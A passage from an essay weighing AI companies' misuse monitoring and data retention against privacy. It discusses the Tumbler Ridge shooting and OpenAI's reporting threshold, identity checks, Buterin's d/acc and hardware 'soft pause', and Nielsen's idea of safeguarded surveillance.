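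Such investigations depend on old conversations, so companies keep them. Under a policy announced in August 2025, Anthropic stores a consumer's conversations for up to five years if the user lets it train on them. Otherwise, it usually keeps them for 30 days after the user deletes them. It may keep conversations that break its rules for two years and the scores from its safety software for seven. Large business customers can negotiate agreements for it to keep almost nothing. Joy's safeguards in 2000 also favoured firms.

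Stored conversations can also be used for purposes unrelated to safety, and this function creep can happen without any government planning it. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because newspapers suing it for copyright infringement wanted evidence. The order lasted until September. The court later made OpenAI hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

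Banning users does little if they can open another account. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The obvious remedy is to check identities. In April 2025 OpenAI began to require a government identity document from organisations that wanted to use some of its advanced models. In February 2026 it introduced "trusted access", which gave security researchers fuller use of its best hacking model if they verified their identity. Anthropic similarly exempts vetted biologists from filters that would otherwise block their work.

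Using strict filters for strangers and looser ones for people who identify themselves blocks less of honest experts' work. This may be the best available compromise for cyber security, where defenders and attackers ask nearly the same questions. But the companies, or the contractors who check documents for them, end up with the names of people who do sensitive work. In October 2025 the chat service Discord admitted that hackers might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents from one of its contractors.

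### The account that OpenAI did not report

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a staff member at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the company's software had flagged the account in a search for misuse that might further violence.

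This was the case Alexander had described, in which OpenAI's staff debated whether to tell the police. The company's rule at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before it would tell them, as SeekYourSounds reported, and OpenAI thought her conversations did not show one. It defended the high threshold by saying that reporting too many people also does harm, for example when police turn up unexpectedly at someone's home. She had also evaded the company's ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI discovered after the shooting, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

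Hardly any Canadian politicians sided with the company. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national threshold at which AI companies would have to report users. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April, Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", Fortune (2026) reported. By then OpenAI had changed its rules, and an executive said it would now refer the same account to the police, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more around the beginning of September, according to The New York Times (2026).

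The case for reporting her is strong in hindsight. OpenAI's staff had read enough to ban her, and a police officer who knew the town might have recognised the danger. But a reporting rule has to work for everyone whose conversations look similar. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Suppose 100 of them were planning a murder, and the company reported 99 of those along with 0.01% of the rest. The police would receive about 80,000 names, and roughly one in 800 would be someone planning a murder. Human reviewers can reduce the share of false reports, but they would have to read a great many innocent people's conversations.

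This pressure came from a terrible crime, grieving families and the threat of damages, not from a ban on technology. Joy predicted something close to this when he said that attacks would lead to surveillance. A company that faces lawsuits for staying silent, but seldom for reporting someone needlessly, has a strong reason to report more.

### Defences with no one at the centre

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, has tried to work out a defensive strategy that avoids this, in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, and a January 2025 update. Its full name, according to Haig's *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto*, is "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which most people shorten to d/acc. He argues that people should speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, preferring those that do not put anyone in charge.

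Cleaner indoor air fits this well, since every building can have its own lamps and filters. Software that programmers can prove to be free of certain flaws also fits, since it protects a computer without reporting to anybody. Buterin also likes cryptography that lets someone prove one fact, such as being a real person, without revealing the rest. Much of what AI companies do to catch misuse fits badly, because it gives a few firms access to the conversations of hundreds of millions of people.

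D/acc is the most consistent answer to Joy's problem from his critics' side. Unlike Postrel, More and Kurzweil, Buterin asks whether each defence requires surveillance. However, his preferred methods mostly reduce the damage from an attack and do little to prevent one. That may be enough against computer viruses and ordinary epidemics, but it is much less reassuring against an engineered plague that spreads before the lamps are installed.

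Buterin partly conceded this in 2025, when he wrote that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, speeding up good technologies will not be enough and people must also slow down the dangerous ones. According to Coinlive, he proposed making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm and, if that proved too weak, building a "soft pause" into the hardware.

The soft pause is designed to need very little surveillance. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so these bodies could not shut down an enemy's chips while keeping a friend's running. If the signatures were withheld, the world's available computing power might fall by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Nobody would have to know who owned a chip or what it was doing. However, chips made without the lock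 would keep working, so someone would still have to inspect the factories. The power to stop so much computing at once is also frightening, even if it can't be used against chosen targets.

### Michael Nielsen's idea of last resort

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has also written a textbook on neural networks, doubts that such defences will always be enough. He fears that scientists will eventually discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe, and that no defence could stop some of them. He therefore asks whether a form of surveillance, which he calls "Provably Beneficial Surveillance", could both prevent catastrophes and protect liberal values.

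Nielsen would have several institutions share control of the system, with incentives to check and even oppose each other, which extends the old idea behind search warrants and the separation of powers. Cryptography would limit what each institution could see. His main example is the DNA records that only an outside authority can unlock. Bostrom's structured transparency has a similar aim, but Nielsen begins with a system that partly exists and asks what people can learn from it.

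Watchers may not understand what they see, just as a nineteenth-century general would have made little sense of the factories that enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs. Defences also create dangers. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax expert at the US Army's biological defence laboratory who had helped with the investigation.

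People often tell Nielsen that pervasive surveillance always leads to totalitarianism. He answers that the kind he is looking for would not, by definition. That is correct, but it doesn't show that such surveillance is possible, and he admits that it may not be. Cryptography can prove that a server never saw an order for DNA, but not that next year's government will keep using that server, and Nielsen points out that someone with a gun can make people hand over their keys. He calls surveillance "an idea of last resort" and says this was the most unpleasant part of his essay to write.

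### A few firms or hundreds of millions of users

A cap on AI training mainly requires watching chip owners and the few thousand specialists at the leading companies, while open access with misuse monitoring requires watching everyone who uses the service. For most users, this means a program scans their messages and finds nothing, but those messages may be about their health, marriage or politics. In total, open access probably exposes far more of people's private lives than a cap does.

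The comparison is not quite fair to open access, because a cap would leave today's models in use and companies would still have to monitor them. If new models could help an amateur make a plague, companies and governments would want to know much more about the people asking questions. A cap that stopped development before then might prevent this closer monitoring by removing one reason for it.

Defenders of misuse monitoring can reply that users accepted the company's terms and can move to a rival with a better privacy policy, and that a company can close their accounts but can't imprison them. This is an important difference from state surveillance. The difference shrinks as employers and schools come to expect people to use AI, and it would nearly disappear if a law of the kind Eby wanted required every large company to report users to the police under the same rules.

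A user can also avoid the companies by running an open-weight model at home, where nobody scans the conversation. That privacy protects dissidents and people with embarrassing illnesses, but also anyone planning an attack. The best open models are only months behind the companies' own, so monitoring by the companies gives society little more than a head start. A government that wanted monitoring to catch nearly everyone would have to restrict open-weight models, which would require much of the same enforcement as a cap on training.

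DNA suppliers are in a better position to catch an attacker who gets his instructions from an unmonitored model, because he may still have to buy DNA from them. They can screen his order without anyone having read his conversations.
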